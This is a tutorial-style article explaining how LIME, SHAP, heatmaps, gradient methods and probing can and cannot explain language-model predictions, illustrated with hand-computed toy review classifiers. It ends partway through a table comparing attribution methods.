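# LIME, heatmaps, TCAV, ACE, SVCCA and t-SNE: what each can show about a language model

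## What does it mean to explain a language model's prediction?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, most often to the next word. Engineers train it on large amounts of text instead of writing its rules themselves. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until the predictions are good. Nobody can tell what strategy the model uses just by reading those numbers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

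*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines explaining a prediction as showing people, in words or pictures, how the parts of an input relate to the model's output. Researchers often also want to know which ideas a model draws on or how its internal numbers are organised. Six tools have become common for these purposes. The oldest, t-SNE (2008), plots high-dimensional data of any kind in two dimensions. LIME (2016) was designed for classifiers of every sort, SVCCA (2017) for comparing the layers of neural networks, and TCAV (2018) and ACE (2019) for image classifiers. Heatmaps, which colour the words of a text by importance, have no single origin.

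### From text to a score

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that a layer computes for a token, or for a whole input, is an activation. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a paper on how models answer yes/no questions about cause and effect, gives a compact account of one layer of a transformer, the design behind most current language models. If h is the activation that comes in, the layer computes:

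u = h + Attention(h)

new h = u + MLP(u)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on each position separately. After the last layer, a map turns the last token's activation into one logit, or raw score, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With only two candidates, "Yes" at logit 2 and "No" at logit 0, "Yes" gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%.

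A model that generates text picks one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs again. An answer of a hundred tokens is a hundred predictions, each of which depends on the ones before it. A classifier runs once per text and has logits for only a few classes, such as "positive" and "negative". Both kinds of model fit the description in *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), which divides a model into an encoder that turns the input into a vector and a classifier that reads the vector. For a text generator, the classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary.

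A classifier's prediction gives us one score to explain, but with a generated paragraph, someone has to choose a token or a stretch of text before using a tool made for single predictions. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, cites recent work that adapts word-scoring methods to outputs of several tokens.

### Two classifiers small enough to compute by hand

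Sun also points out that nobody can observe a language model's true reasoning, so we can't check an explanation against it. A toy model avoids this problem because its designer specified its reasoning.

Take a program that sorts product reviews and looks for three words. Let g, n and t be 1 when a review contains "good", "not" and "sponsored", and 0 otherwise. The hidden layer has two numbers:

h1 = g − 2gn

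h2 = t

Model A computes the score f = h1 + 2h2. Model B computes f = h1. A score above 0 means "positive", and any other score means "negative". The table covers all eight possible inputs.

| Words in the review | h1 | h2 | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of the three, or only "not" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "not", "good" | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| "sponsored", with or without "not" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
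| "good", "sponsored" | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| "not", "good", "sponsored" | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The first hidden number represents praise and its negation, and the second indicates whether "sponsored" is present. Both models have the same hidden layer and differ only in how they use it. On "not good, sponsored", model B gives −1 and correctly classifies the review as negative. Model A adds 2 for "sponsored", which brings the total to 1, and outputs "positive". It uses the word as a shortcut for the opinion, perhaps because sponsored reviews in the training data were nearly always favourable.

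Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. But it relied heavily on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection to either topic. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Because we know how models A and B work, we can check each tool's output against the mechanism. But a known mechanism does not always give a unique score for each word. Suppose we build up model A's score for "not good, sponsored" by adding one word at a time. "Sponsored" adds 2 regardless of the order. If we add "good" before "not", "good" adds 1 and "not" subtracts 2. If we add "not" first, it changes nothing, and "good" then subtracts 1. Both orders give the correct total. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong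 and Commey, 2026) surveys methods of this kind and concludes that none is free of assumptions, since each has to define, for instance, what it means for a word to be absent. It is fair to expect a tool to show that "sponsored" matters a lot in A and not at all in B, without obscuring how "good" and "not" work together.

### Words, concepts and the layout of activations

LIME and heatmaps are used to find which words mattered to a prediction. Sarpong and Commey call this narrow task "attribution", which means dividing a single prediction, usually a logit, among the parts of the input. TCAV and ACE deal with concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as negation or praise. SVCCA and t-SNE deal with the activations themselves. SVCCA measures how similar two sets of activations are, and t-SNE draws a map in which inputs with similar activations tend to lie close together. Neither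 method uses the model's output, so neither explains a prediction on its own.

| Tool | Use | What it needs | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | find the words that moved a prediction | outputs only, for many altered copies of the input | one input |
| Heatmap | show word scores as colours | outputs, gradients or attention weights, depending on the scoring method | one input |
| TCAV | test whether a chosen concept affects a class | activations, gradients, labelled examples of the concept | one class |
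| ACE | look for concepts that affect a class | activations, gradients, inputs from the class, no concept labels | one class |
| SVCCA | compare two layers or two models | activations of both for the same inputs | a set of inputs |
| t-SNE | display one layer | activations for many inputs | a set of inputs |

A gradient here is the rate at which a score changes when one of the numbers used to compute it changes slightly. Computing gradients and reading activations both require access to the model's internals. LIME requires neither, so it can be used on a model offered only as an online service, provided the service returns scores.

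The last column of the table matters when people quote results. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the preprint that introduced TCAV, separates local explanations, which hold for one input and its close neighbours, from global ones, which hold for most inputs of a class. A local explanation of Model A may not hold globally. In the review "not good", deleting "not" raises the score from −1 to 1, but in a review without "good", deleting "not" changes nothing. So "this model relies on negation" is true of the first review and false of the second. By contrast, "sponsored adds 2" holds for every review that contains the word.

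### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince its readers and still be wrong about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sets out the two terms that most of the field now uses for this distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

Suppose a tool explains model A's prediction for "good, sponsored" by highlighting "good". Readers would accept this explanation because a review that calls a product good should count as positive. But two of the three points come from "sponsored", and A would still output "positive" without "good". The highlighting is plausible but mostly unfaithful, and because it looks sensible, readers would not look for the shortcut. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's estimate that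 a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't establish whether the explanations match the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that raters who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that users do better work with an explanation isn't enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking output and make better decisions, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Sun treats this kind of practical benefit as a separate quality, utility.

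An explanation is simpler than the model, so it loses something, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than requiring it to be perfect. An explanation may be more faithful for one task, or for one region of inputs, than for another. This seems right, but it requires tests that measure the degree of faithfulness.

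### Present, used, reasoned with

People often misunderstand what happens inside language models because they don't distinguish between three claims, each stronger than the last: that some information is present in the activations, that the model uses it, and that the model reasons with it in several steps.

The presence of information in a layer is the easiest to establish. Researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier, to predict some property from the layer's activations. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. Belinkov (2021) stresses in the review *Probing Classifiers* that this reveals little about the model's behaviour. Researchers train the probe after the model has learned its task, so the probe's success shows only that the activations correlate with the property, which the model may not use in its predictions. In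 the toy example, a probe on h2 would detect "sponsored" perfectly in both models. Setting h2 to zero and recomputing the scores for "not good, sponsored" shows which model uses it. Model A's score drops from 1 to −1, which changes its verdict, while model B's score stays at −1.

Elazar and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERT, a Google model trained to fill in hidden words. From the activations that feed BERT's word prediction, a probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. The team then removed every direction in the activations from which a linear probe could read that information. Word prediction accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas removing the same number of random directions cut it only to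 89.7%. These figures are for text that included the word BERT had to predict. With the word hidden, removing the phrase information lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found a sharper split between what can be read from a model's activations and what the model uses in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets, where predicting a closing bracket requires knowing which opening bracket is still unmatched. Nesting depth could be read from the activations, but erasing the directions that carried it had almost no effect. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points on the harder versions of the task, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point. The models had only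 two layers, so the result may not carry over to large ones. Other interventions also indicated that the depth and distance directions do help to compute where the attention goes. Elazar and colleagues likewise suspect that BERT processes phrase boundaries at an earlier stage. Erasing information at one point in a network therefore tests only whether the network uses it from that point onwards.

The gap shows up in larger models and on more practical questions. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes trials in which a model chose the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. A probe on the final layer still identified the correct answer 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, some activations in the middle layers influenced the predicted count although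 a probe could barely read the count from them. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that a part of the network has no effect on the prediction.

The third claim requires the model to work out an intermediate result and then build on it, which is more than using a piece of information. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, study prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". To reason to the answer, a model would first have to identify Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt does not name, and then recall who his mother was. A model could instead have learned a direct link between the song and the mother's name, and the output would look the same.

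To tell these apart, researchers have to intervene on the middle step. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example on a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, activity representing Texas appeared first, and the model then used it to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, the output became "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model took two steps on this question, but not that it does so on others. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which performance on multi-step questions fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers excluded direct shortcuts from the first entity to the answer. *Why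 Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also cites studies in which the model retrieved the right intermediate entity but its later layers often did not use it.

Models A and B can illustrate presence and use, but they are too small for a chain of reasoning. Their only intermediate result is h1, which combines "good" and "not" before the final score.

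## How does LIME find the words behind a prediction?

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deletes words from a text at random, sends the shortened copies to the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula that predicts those scores from the words left in each copy. The formula has one weight per word, and these weights are the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* by Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the method.

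### From deleted words to weights

LIME represents a text x with d distinct words as a row of d ones. It represents a copy z as a row z′, with a 1 for each word kept and a 0 for each word removed. With the words in the order "good", "not", "sponsored", the text "not good, sponsored" is (1, 1, 1) and the copy without "good" is (0, 1, 1). The model may process the text in a far more complicated form, but the surrogate uses only the ones and zeros because people can read them.

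*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) describes how LIME's public software makes the copies. For each copy, the software picks a number from 1 to d, the number of distinct words in the text, with every number equally likely. It then picks that many distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them. By default it makes 5,000 copies. The model returns a score f(z) for each copy z, usually the probability of the class being explained.

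Copies that stay close to the original should count for more, so LIME gives each copy a proximity weight:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is the distance between the text and the copy, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For text, D is the cosine distance, which equals 1 − √(1 − the share of distinct words deleted). At the software's default width (σ² = 0.125), a copy of a ten-word text gets a weight of 0.98 with one word missing, 0.50 with five missing and 0.02 with nine missing.

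The surrogate is a weighted sum, s(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + … + w_d z′_d. (Ribeiro and colleagues call it g, but that letter already stands for "good" in models A and B.) LIME looks for the surrogate that minimises

L(f, s, πₓ) + Ω(s), where L(f, s, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − s(z′))²

L sums the squared errors over all the copies, each multiplied by the copy's proximity weight. Ω penalizes complexity. For text, it is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite otherwise, which limits the explanation to K words.

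LIME chooses the K words with Lasso, because trying every possible set of K words would take too long. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. As LIME lowers the penalty, words enter the formula one after another, and LIME stops when it has K of them. It then drops the penalty and computes the final weights for those K words by weighted least squares.

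### LIME on "not good, sponsored"

A three-word review has only eight deletion patterns, counting the full text, so we can list them all instead of sampling. The table compares model A's score for each pattern with two linear fits. The first fit weights all eight patterns equally. The second uses only the full text and the three copies missing one word.

| Words kept | Score of A | Fit to all eight | Fit to single deletions |
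|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| "good" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "not" | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| "not", "good" | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| "sponsored" | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| "good", "sponsored" | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| "not", "sponsored" | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| "not", "good", "sponsored" | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The first fit gives "good" a weight of 0, "not" −1 and "sponsored" +2, with an intercept of 0.5. The second gives the same words weights of −1, −2 and +2, with an intercept of 2. Both fits reveal the "sponsored" shortcut, but they give the other two words different weights.

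In this review, deleting "good" raises the score from 1 to 2, so the second fit gives it −1. Over all eight patterns, "good" adds 1 whenever "not" is absent and subtracts 1 whenever "not" is present, so its average effect is zero. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 0 that model A ignores "good", or from the −1 that it treats praise as criticism. Model A's formula contains the product −2gn, but a weighted sum has no term for a product, so the fit has to split the effect of the combination between the two words.

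The first fit explains 5/6 of the variance in the eight scores, because their squared distances from the mean add up to 12 and the fit's squared errors add up to 2. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting an estimate of how faithful the fit is to the model along with the explanation, since some models are too non-linear for any linear fit to be accurate, even close to the input. But a good fit on the texts it uses doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for other texts. The second fit is perfect on its four texts, yet it predicts 4 for "sponsored" alone, where model A gives 2.

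The two fits are the extremes of a range that σ controls. Straight-line distance, which Ribeiro and colleagues use for images, makes the arithmetic easiest because D² is then the number of deleted words. If every pattern occurs once, the weights for model A are as follows.

| Width σ | Proximity weight with one word deleted | "good" | "not" | "sponsored" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.96 | −1.96 | +2 |
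| 1 | 0.37 | −0.46 | −1.46 | +2 |
| 2 | 0.78 | −0.12 | −1.12 | +2 |
| very large | 1 | 0 | −1 | +2 |

Every word's weight depends on the width except that of "sponsored", because that word doesn't interact with the others. In a real text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" had a negative weight at about two-fifths of the default width and a positive weight above about four-fifths. They know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

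LIME's weights also depend on which output we choose to explain. If we replace model A's score with its verdict (1 for "positive", 0 for "negative") and weight all eight patterns equally, "good" gets +0.25, "not" −0.25 and "sponsored" +0.75. "Good" now seems to count toward a positive verdict, although the model and the texts haven't changed.

### What the theory guarantees

Mardaoui and Garreau worked out the weights that LIME approaches as the number of copies grows, leaving aside the step that selects K words. They show that these weights are linear in the model, so the weights for the sum of two models are the sums of the weights for each. They also show that a model that only detects one word gets a weight of 1 for that word and 0 for all others. Model A is model B plus twice a detector for "sponsored", so LIME's weights for the two models differ by exactly 2 for "sponsored" and are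 the same for every other word, whatever the width.

Their formula also shows an error that is large in short texts. At the default width, it gives "sponsored" a weight of about +0.35 in model B, even though model B ignores the word. This happens because the software deletes at least one word from every copy it samples, so "not" and "good" occur together only in the copy without "sponsored". That copy has model B's lowest score, and the fit assigns part of the drop to the missing word. For model A, the same calculation gives about −0.17, −1.17 and +2.35.

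These stray weights matter less in longer texts, since with a wide neighbourhood they shrink roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of distinct words. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. The classifier returned 1 if the review contained "food", or if it contained both "about" and "everything". LIME gave large weights to these three words and weights near zero to the rest, as the formula predicted. For linear models that take word frequencies as input, each word's weight was close to its coefficient in the model multiplied by its frequency score and a constant of about 1.36. This is good evidence that LIME works on simple models, but transformers are more complex.

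*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) extends the analysis to a text model with attention, in which a placeholder for unknown words replaces each deleted word. With many copies and a wide neighbourhood, a word's weight is about 3/2 times the amount by which its contribution exceeds the placeholder's, averaged over the model's parallel attention units, called heads. The weight therefore measures the effect of replacing the word with that particular placeholder, so a word can receive a lot of attention and still get a weight near zero if the placeholder would have contributed about as much.

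### SHAP, a relative with different weights

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a different choice of proximity weights turns LIME's regression into a way of computing Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Their method, SHAP, treats the words as the players and the score as the payoff. The value of word j is

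φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ f(S with j) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. This is the average change in the score when word j joins, over all orders in which we could add the words. In model A, as we saw earlier, the effects of "good" and "not" depend on which comes first. Averaging over the orders gives 0 for "good", −1 for "not" and +2 for "sponsored". These values add up to 1, which is model A's score for the review.

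To get these values from a regression, SHAP weights each copy that keeps k of the d words by (d − 1) / (C · k · (d − k)), where C is the number of different copies with k words. The weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, which forces the surrogate to match the model on both. For model A, the other six copies each get a weight of 1/3. In longer texts, SHAP gives high weights to both nearly empty and nearly complete copies, whereas LIME gives nearly empty copies very little weight.

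The equal-weight LIME fit has the same three word weights, but they and its intercept of 0.5 add up to 1.5, while the true score is 1. Lundberg and Lee use the term local accuracy for when this sum equals the true score. They prove that Shapley values are the only weights that have this property and two others: a missing word gets a weight of zero, and a word's weight never falls when the model changes so that the word contributes more.

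The word weights of the two methods agree on model A only because no more than two of its words interact. If a score rose by 1 only when three words occurred together, each word would get 1/3 from SHAP and 1/4 from the equal-weight fit. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of SHAP, likewise found that LIME's exponential kernel distributes non-linear effects differently. SHAP's guarantees determine how an interaction is divided among the words, but they don't reveal the interaction, and "good" still gets 0 in a model that depends on it.

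### Judging a whole model from a few explanations

Ribeiro and colleagues added SP-LIME to help people judge a whole model as well as single predictions. It picks a few texts for them to inspect. SP-LIME runs LIME on a collection of texts and gives each word an importance equal to the square root of its summed absolute weights across those texts. It then picks texts one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from words not yet covered.

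In model A, with all deletion patterns weighted equally, "good" has weights of 1, 0 and 1 in the reviews "good", "not good" and "good, sponsored", so its importance is √2, or about 1.41. "Sponsored" also has an importance of √2, and "not" has an importance of 1. SP-LIME picks "good, sponsored" first because its words have a combined importance of about 2.83. The review "good" would then add no new words, so SP-LIME picks "not good" second, which adds the remaining word, "not".

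In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers that were small by today's standards. In one experiment, they trained decision trees and logistic regressions on book and DVD reviews and limited each model to ten words per review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is direct evidence that its explanations were faithful to the models, although recall doesn't measure whether the weights had the right sign or size.

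In another experiment, the researchers trained a second version of the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", after removing many such words by hand. The original had an accuracy of 94.0% on held-out newsgroup posts, against 88.6% for the cleaned version. On newly collected web pages about atheism and Christianity, the original got 57.3% and the cleaned version got 69.0%. Anyone who chose by held-out accuracy, the usual test, would have picked the worse classifier. Workers without machine learning expertise saw six-word explanations from both classifiers for six texts, and were good at picking the better classifier. They did even better when SP-LIME had chosen the texts.

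The workers could also repair the bad classifier by marking words for removal. Each round took 3.6 minutes per person, and over three rounds their changes clearly raised the classifier's accuracy on the web pages. Deleting the highlighted words would hardly have helped if they had played no role in the predictions.

In a last test, on images, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. LIME seems well suited to finding shortcuts like this one and "sponsored" in model A, where one visible part of the input has a strong effect of its own.

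### Different runs, different words

Because LIME samples its copies at random, two runs on the same text can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran it 100 times on each of several newsgroup posts. When the task was to separate electronics posts from cryptography posts, LIME selected the same three words in every run on one post, "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". When the task was to separate atheism posts from Christianity posts, the selected words could differ between runs, and many of those selected often were uninformative. The classifiers were right on more than 90% of test posts in both tasks.

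An uninformative word in LIME's explanation may be one the classifier really uses, as "Posting" was, so it doesn't prove that LIME failed. But variation between runs can't come from the model, which stays the same. Some of it probably comes from the limit of K words, because when two words at the cut-off have nearly equal weights, a little noise determines which one appears.

More copies reduce the noise. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights converge as the number of copies grows, but the number their theorem requires grows with the ninth power of d and, at the default width, includes a factor of e¹⁶⁰. Far fewer can be enough, since 5,000 copies gave weights close to the predicted ones in their experiments. It is sensible to repeat LIME with different random seeds and ignore words that appear in only some of the explanations.

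Running LIME repeatedly doesn't help if the neighbourhood is wrong. Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME on artificial numerical data, where a decision tree split the inputs into regions and a different set of features mattered in each. With the default neighbourhood width, LIME mostly picked the features that separated the regions. When they sampled from a neighbourhood a tenth as wide around one input, LIME found the features that mattered there.

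Several later variants make LIME more stable, for example by using fixed copies or a Bayesian surrogate. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues point out in *LIME-LLM* (2026) that these variants typically still delete words, which causes a separate problem.

### Fluent copies instead of broken sentences

Deleting words from "The movie was bad" can produce "movie bad". A language model has seen little text like this in training, so its score may reflect the broken grammar rather than the missing words. Models A and B don't have this problem because they ignore grammar. LIME may accurately describe how a transformer behaves on fragments that no user would write.

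*LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to write the copies. Ordinary LIME can only use words from the original text, and its copies may all fall into one class. LLiMe's copies can include new words, and the procedure ensures that they cover every class the classifier distinguishes. LLiMe also returns the edits that would change the prediction most. These may be more useful than a list of weights to a customer whose complaint a filter has rejected.

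Mihaila and colleagues object that a free paraphrase changes wording, syntax and tone at once, so the regression can't separate their effects on the score. Their own method, LIME-LLM, first fixes a row of ones and zeros and then prompts a language model to write exactly one text that fits it. Words marked 1 must stay unchanged, and the language model fills the other positions. In half of the texts, called "neutral", the replacements should preserve the predicted class, while in the other half, called "boundary", they should push the prediction towards another class. The classifier then scores all the texts, and LIME-LLM fits a weighted linear model to the scores, as LIME does. The proximity weights combine word overlap with similarity of meaning.

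Suppose we keep "good" and "sponsored" in our review and ask a language model to replace "not" so that the review is negative. It might write "hardly good, sponsored". People would read this as criticism, but "hardly" isn't in model A's vocabulary, so model A gives the review a score of 3. This mismatch doesn't distort the explanation, because the fit uses model A's score rather than the sentiment we asked for. But a 0 now means that the language model replaced the word, so a word's weight depends on which substitutes the language model chose.

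Mihaila and colleagues compared the methods on BERT classifiers for sentiment, hate speech and grammatical acceptability, with 50 texts per task. For each text they used only 20 copies, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored each method by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that the method ranks a word from the reference explanation above a word outside it. Random ranking gives 0.5.

| Method | Sentiment | Hate speech | Acceptability |
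|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM's gains over LIME are 34%, 87% and 135%, measured against human annotations of the words that justify each label, not against the classifier's behaviour. Mihaila and colleagues call this fidelity, but the experiment measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. For the review "good, sponsored", annotators would surely mark "good". LIME gives "good" +1 and "sponsored" +2 in model A, which is exactly right, but it would get a ROC-AUC of 0 because it ranks "sponsored" higher. An explanation that left out the shortcut, "sponsored", would get 1. The researchers included only texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, but that wouldn't exclude this review, because model A labels it correctly too.

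The percentage gains will also be hard to interpret until someone explains why LIME's scores on the last two tasks are far below 0.5. Those scores varied by only about 0.003 over 30 random seeds, so sampling noise can't explain them. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.664 and 0.745, better than LIME-LLM on both tasks, so the cause must be systematic, perhaps how signs were handled or which class LIME was explaining. LIME-LLM's lead over integrated gradients, a scoring method that needs the model's internals, is smaller. That method scored 0.665, 0.579 and 0.540.

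The comparison may also favour LIME-LLM because its boundary copies preferentially replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and annotators tend to mark the same words. According to an appendix, a language model drafted the reference explanations for the sentiment and acceptability tasks and two people checked them, although the main text describes independent human labelling. We therefore don't yet know whether LIME-LLM is more faithful than LIME, though these problems aren't evidence against the idea of using fluent copies.

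### The cost for large models

LIME takes time mainly because it runs the model once for each altered copy of the input. In 2016, explaining a random forest's prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one prediction from a large image network took about ten minutes. If the language model is a paid online service, LIME's default setting requires 5,000 requests to explain a single classification.

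Fluent copies shift the computation to the model that writes them. In tests by Mihaila and colleagues, LIME-LLM generated all 20 copies of a text with one request and took about 58 minutes for 150 texts. LLiMe made 3,550 requests and took 11 hours. It also failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

*PLEX* (Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva, 2025) explains a new sentence without making altered copies of it. It first runs LIME or SHAP on about 400 sentences per class and stores the word scores, then trains a small network on the classifier's activations. For each word, the network takes the word's activation and the activation that BERT uses to summarise the whole sentence, transforms both in the same way and measures how similar their directions are. Training pushes this similarity towards the stored score.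 Explaining a new sentence then takes one run of the classifier and one pass through the small network.

PLEX took 0.52 seconds on short sentences, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME and SHAP with 256 copies. On long sentences and the largest classifier, it needed about 11 billion arithmetic operations, compared with about 41 trillion for 4,096 copies. But PLEX first needs one to three hours to prepare the scores and about six hours of training, and the researchers had to repeat this for each of their four classifiers. It therefore saves time only when someone needs many explanations of the same model. PLEX also needs the model's activations, so it can't replace LIME where only the outputs are available.

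Rahulamathavan and colleagues report that PLEX has more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but agreement varies with what is counted. On the emotion classifier, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, while their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by about 50%. On the depression classifier, PLEX and SHAP agreed on whether a word counted for or against the class for more than 75% of all words and 98% of those with scores of at least 0.05. Even if PLEX matched LIME perfectly, it would only be a fast copy, trained to reproduce LIME's dependence on neighbourhood width and its reactions to broken sentences.

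## What does a heatmap over the words show?

A heatmap commonly uses red for words that raise the score, blue for words that lower it, and stronger colours for larger numbers. The numbers can be LIME weights, the effects of deleting single words, gradients or attention weights. The meaning of the colours depends on the method, so readers need to know which one was used. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that two methods ranked the words in the same order of importance, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

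The display can also mislead. If a program scales the colours so that the top word always gets the darkest shade, a word that moved the score by 0.01 in one heatmap looks as important as a word that moved it by 10 in another. If the program shows absolute values, readers can't tell which words raised the score and which lowered it.

### How a word gets a gradient

A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, but a token can't change by a tiny amount, since there is no word a thousandth of the way from "good" to "bad". However, the model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and the numbers in that vector can change by any amount. One backward pass through the network gives the rate at which the score changes with each of these numbers.

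For token i with embedding eᵢ, the result is a vector ∇ᵢf as long as the embedding itself. A heatmap needs one number per token, and there are two common ways to get it:

gradient norm = ‖∇ᵢf‖

gradient times input = ∇ᵢf · eᵢ

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, so it is never negative. It measures how quickly the score would change if the embedding moved slightly in the direction that affects the score most. The moved embedding usually doesn't match any word's embedding.

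Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the products. This estimates how much the score would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming the gradient stayed the same throughout. For a linear model the estimate is exact. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that people usually want to know what happens when a word disappears, which is a large change. A gradient can be used to predict the effect only if the model is roughly linear over the whole distance, and ordinary training does nothing to encourage that.

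*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a small example of this failure. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, even though changing x to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

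Sundararajan and colleagues solve this by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′, which stands for an empty input, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance covered. In the example above, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For text, i indexes the entries of the embeddings, and the program adds up the results for each token.

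The scores have a property called completeness, which corresponds to SHAP's local accuracy:

Σ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrals add up all the small changes in f along the line. In practice a program averages the gradient over a limited number of points, and users can easily check whether it used enough by comparing the sum of the scores with the difference between the two outputs. Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed between 20 and 300 points to get within 5%, and between 100 and 1,000 for a translation system.

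### Five maps of "not good, sponsored"

To compute gradients for model A, let g, n and t take any value instead of only 0 and 1, so that each acts as an embedding with a single entry. The score is f = g − 2gn + 2t, and its gradients are

∂f/∂g = 1 − 2n, ∂f/∂n = −2g, ∂f/∂t = 2

For "not good, sponsored", all three inputs are 1.

| Method | "good" | "not" | "sponsored" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
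| Gradient times input | −1 | −2 | +2 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 0 | −1 | +2 | 1 |
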